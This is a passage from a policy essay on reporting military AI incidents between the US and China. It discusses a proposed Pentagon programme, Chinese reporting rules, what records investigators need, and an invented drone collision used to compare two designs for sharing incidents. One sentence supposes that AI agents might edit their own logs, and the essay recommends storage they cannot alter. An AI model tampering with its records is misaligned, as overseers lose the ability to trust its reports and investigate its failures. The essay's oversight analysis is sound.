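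In May 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon, using a much wider definition of an incident. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the definition covers events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside approved limits, or performs materially worse than it should.

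The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship would fit the wide definition, because the chatbot's false answer could foreseeably have caused harm. It probably would not fit the narrow one, because once officials had cancelled the operation there was no emergency left to respond to.

A narrow definition suits an emergency line, because an officer is more likely to read each message carefully when three arrive a year than when three arrive a day. A wide definition suits learning, because the same fault may cause many harmless errors before it causes a serious one. Governments could use both, provided they do not send every poor classification over the emergency line. Tsinghua University's security centre in Beijing, CISS, suggests organising the US–China dialogue around misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Most military failures that rivals reported would probably fall under malfunction.

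### What each state needs at home

Each government needs a common definition of an incident for its army, navy, air force and intelligence agencies. It also needs to require their members and contractors to report incidents internally, give some protection to those who do, and preserve the records.

The United States has been working on the first two for years. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) describes the Pentagon's planned collection of AI failures that developers could learn from, which its staff could not yet use. The DoD Inspector General found that the department's general AI policy was still a draft in June 2024, although the deputy defence secretary had ordered it in February 2022.

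The House proposal of May 2026 would go further, because Pentagon staff and contractors could report incidents and the programme would protect their disclosures. Wiley called it the first of its kind, which suggests that the Pentagon had no equivalent programme. Many of the proposal's details were still vague. The American military has long investigated its own accidents thoroughly, but an investigation usually starts because something has crashed or somebody has been hurt. A chatbot's false answer may do no visible damage, so somebody has to report it.

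Outsiders know far less about how the Chinese military handles AI failures. It may have a good internal system that it keeps secret. China's civilian rules are more visible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies China and the European Union as the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

Chinese companies tell the public much less. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies in the two countries and found that 60% of the American companies, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks from their products. Officials in Beijing may therefore receive reports that outsiders never see. But the duty to report is a civilian one, and a Chinese drone squadron may not have to tell anyone when its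 software fails.

Records are the hardest of the three for uncrewed systems. The US Navy could reconstruct the Gettysburg shootings closely because the ship and her crew survived. If a drone sinks, its data may be lost, so it needs a recorder that floats or must regularly send its data to shore. Investigators also need the exact version of the software, which engineers may have replaced several times before a review. In the chatbot case, they would need the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers. AI agents' logs must be stored where the agents cannot edit them.

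Karson and Koh argue that the two governments should not wait until these preparations are complete, because building a channel will also take time. They are right about urgent warnings, which require little more than an officer on duty, a short form and someone to call. But exchanging information about the causes of incidents requires all three preparations. Without them, each government will mostly report what its forces happened to notice.

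### One collision, two designs

In this invented example, country A's unarmed surveillance drone is flying over international waters in March. It loses its radio link at 14:00. At 14:06 it hits an uncrewed helicopter hovering beside a frigate from country B, and both aircraft fall into the sea.

Each country knows only part of the cause. B's frigate had been jamming radio signals, which cut the drone's link. A's collision-avoidance software had ignored the helicopter because its designers had set it to discard slow-moving radar objects as birds or waves. In late January the same software had nearly flown another drone into one of A's own helicopters, but B doesn't know about that.

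Suppose the two countries have agreed on fast notices and a joint review every November. At 14:15, A's duty officer calls B's navy. She reports that an unarmed drone lost contact at 14:00, that nobody ordered it to approach the frigate and that none of A's other aircraft are heading there. The frigate's captain had thought A might be trying to blind his ship before an attack. He keeps his weapons ready, but he can watch the radar for anything else approaching, and it shows nothing.

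If A's control station had sent the notice automatically at 14:01, the frigate would have had five minutes to move its helicopter. But automatic notices would also produce many trivial messages, because drones often lose their links briefly and recover.

At the review in November, B brings its radar recording of the last six minutes, which A lacks because the drone's log sank. The recording shows that the drone never tried to turn. A's officers explain that the software discarded the helicopter as clutter. B now has to decide whether to mention the jamming. Mentioning it would show A how well the jammer works at that distance, but otherwise A may spend months looking for a fault in a radio that was working. Neither side brings up the January near miss during the review.

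Under the other design, the two governments exchange lists every January of what caused their AI failures in the previous year. The lists omit dates, places and units. A's list includes the line "Collision-avoidance software discarded slow-moving aircraft as clutter (two events)". B's engineers read it, check their own drones and find that two types have the same fault. They could not have learned from the joint review that A's failure had happened twice.

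The list reaches B ten months after the collision, too late to help the captain. If failures were spread evenly through the year, the other side would read about them in an annual list six months later on average. Quarterly lists would cut the average delay to about six weeks, but each list would be shorter, and a reader could more easily match its entries to particular events. B will recognise the collision even without a date, since it was there, so leaving out the date hides only the near miss. B's own list leaves out the jammer, which had worked as intended.

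**Illustration: what each design would achieve and give away**

| | Fast notice and yearly joint review | Yearly lists of causes |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's fear of an attack | A's call gives him a reason to wait | No effect |
| The software fault | B hears about it in November and can ask questions | B reads about it in January |
| The near miss | Stays secret | B learns that there was a second event |
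| The jamming | A learns of it only if B admits it | A does not learn of it |
| What A gives away | Its drone flew on without a link and missed a hovering helicopter | Its software missed slow aircraft twice |
| What B gives away | Its radar recording, and perhaps the jammer's effect | Causes of its own failures |

The two countries could adopt both designs, since the lists would add little to what A had already disclosed about the collision. But neither design would have prevented the collision, because A had known about the fault since January and had not repaired it by March, and B would not have heard about the near miss until the following year.
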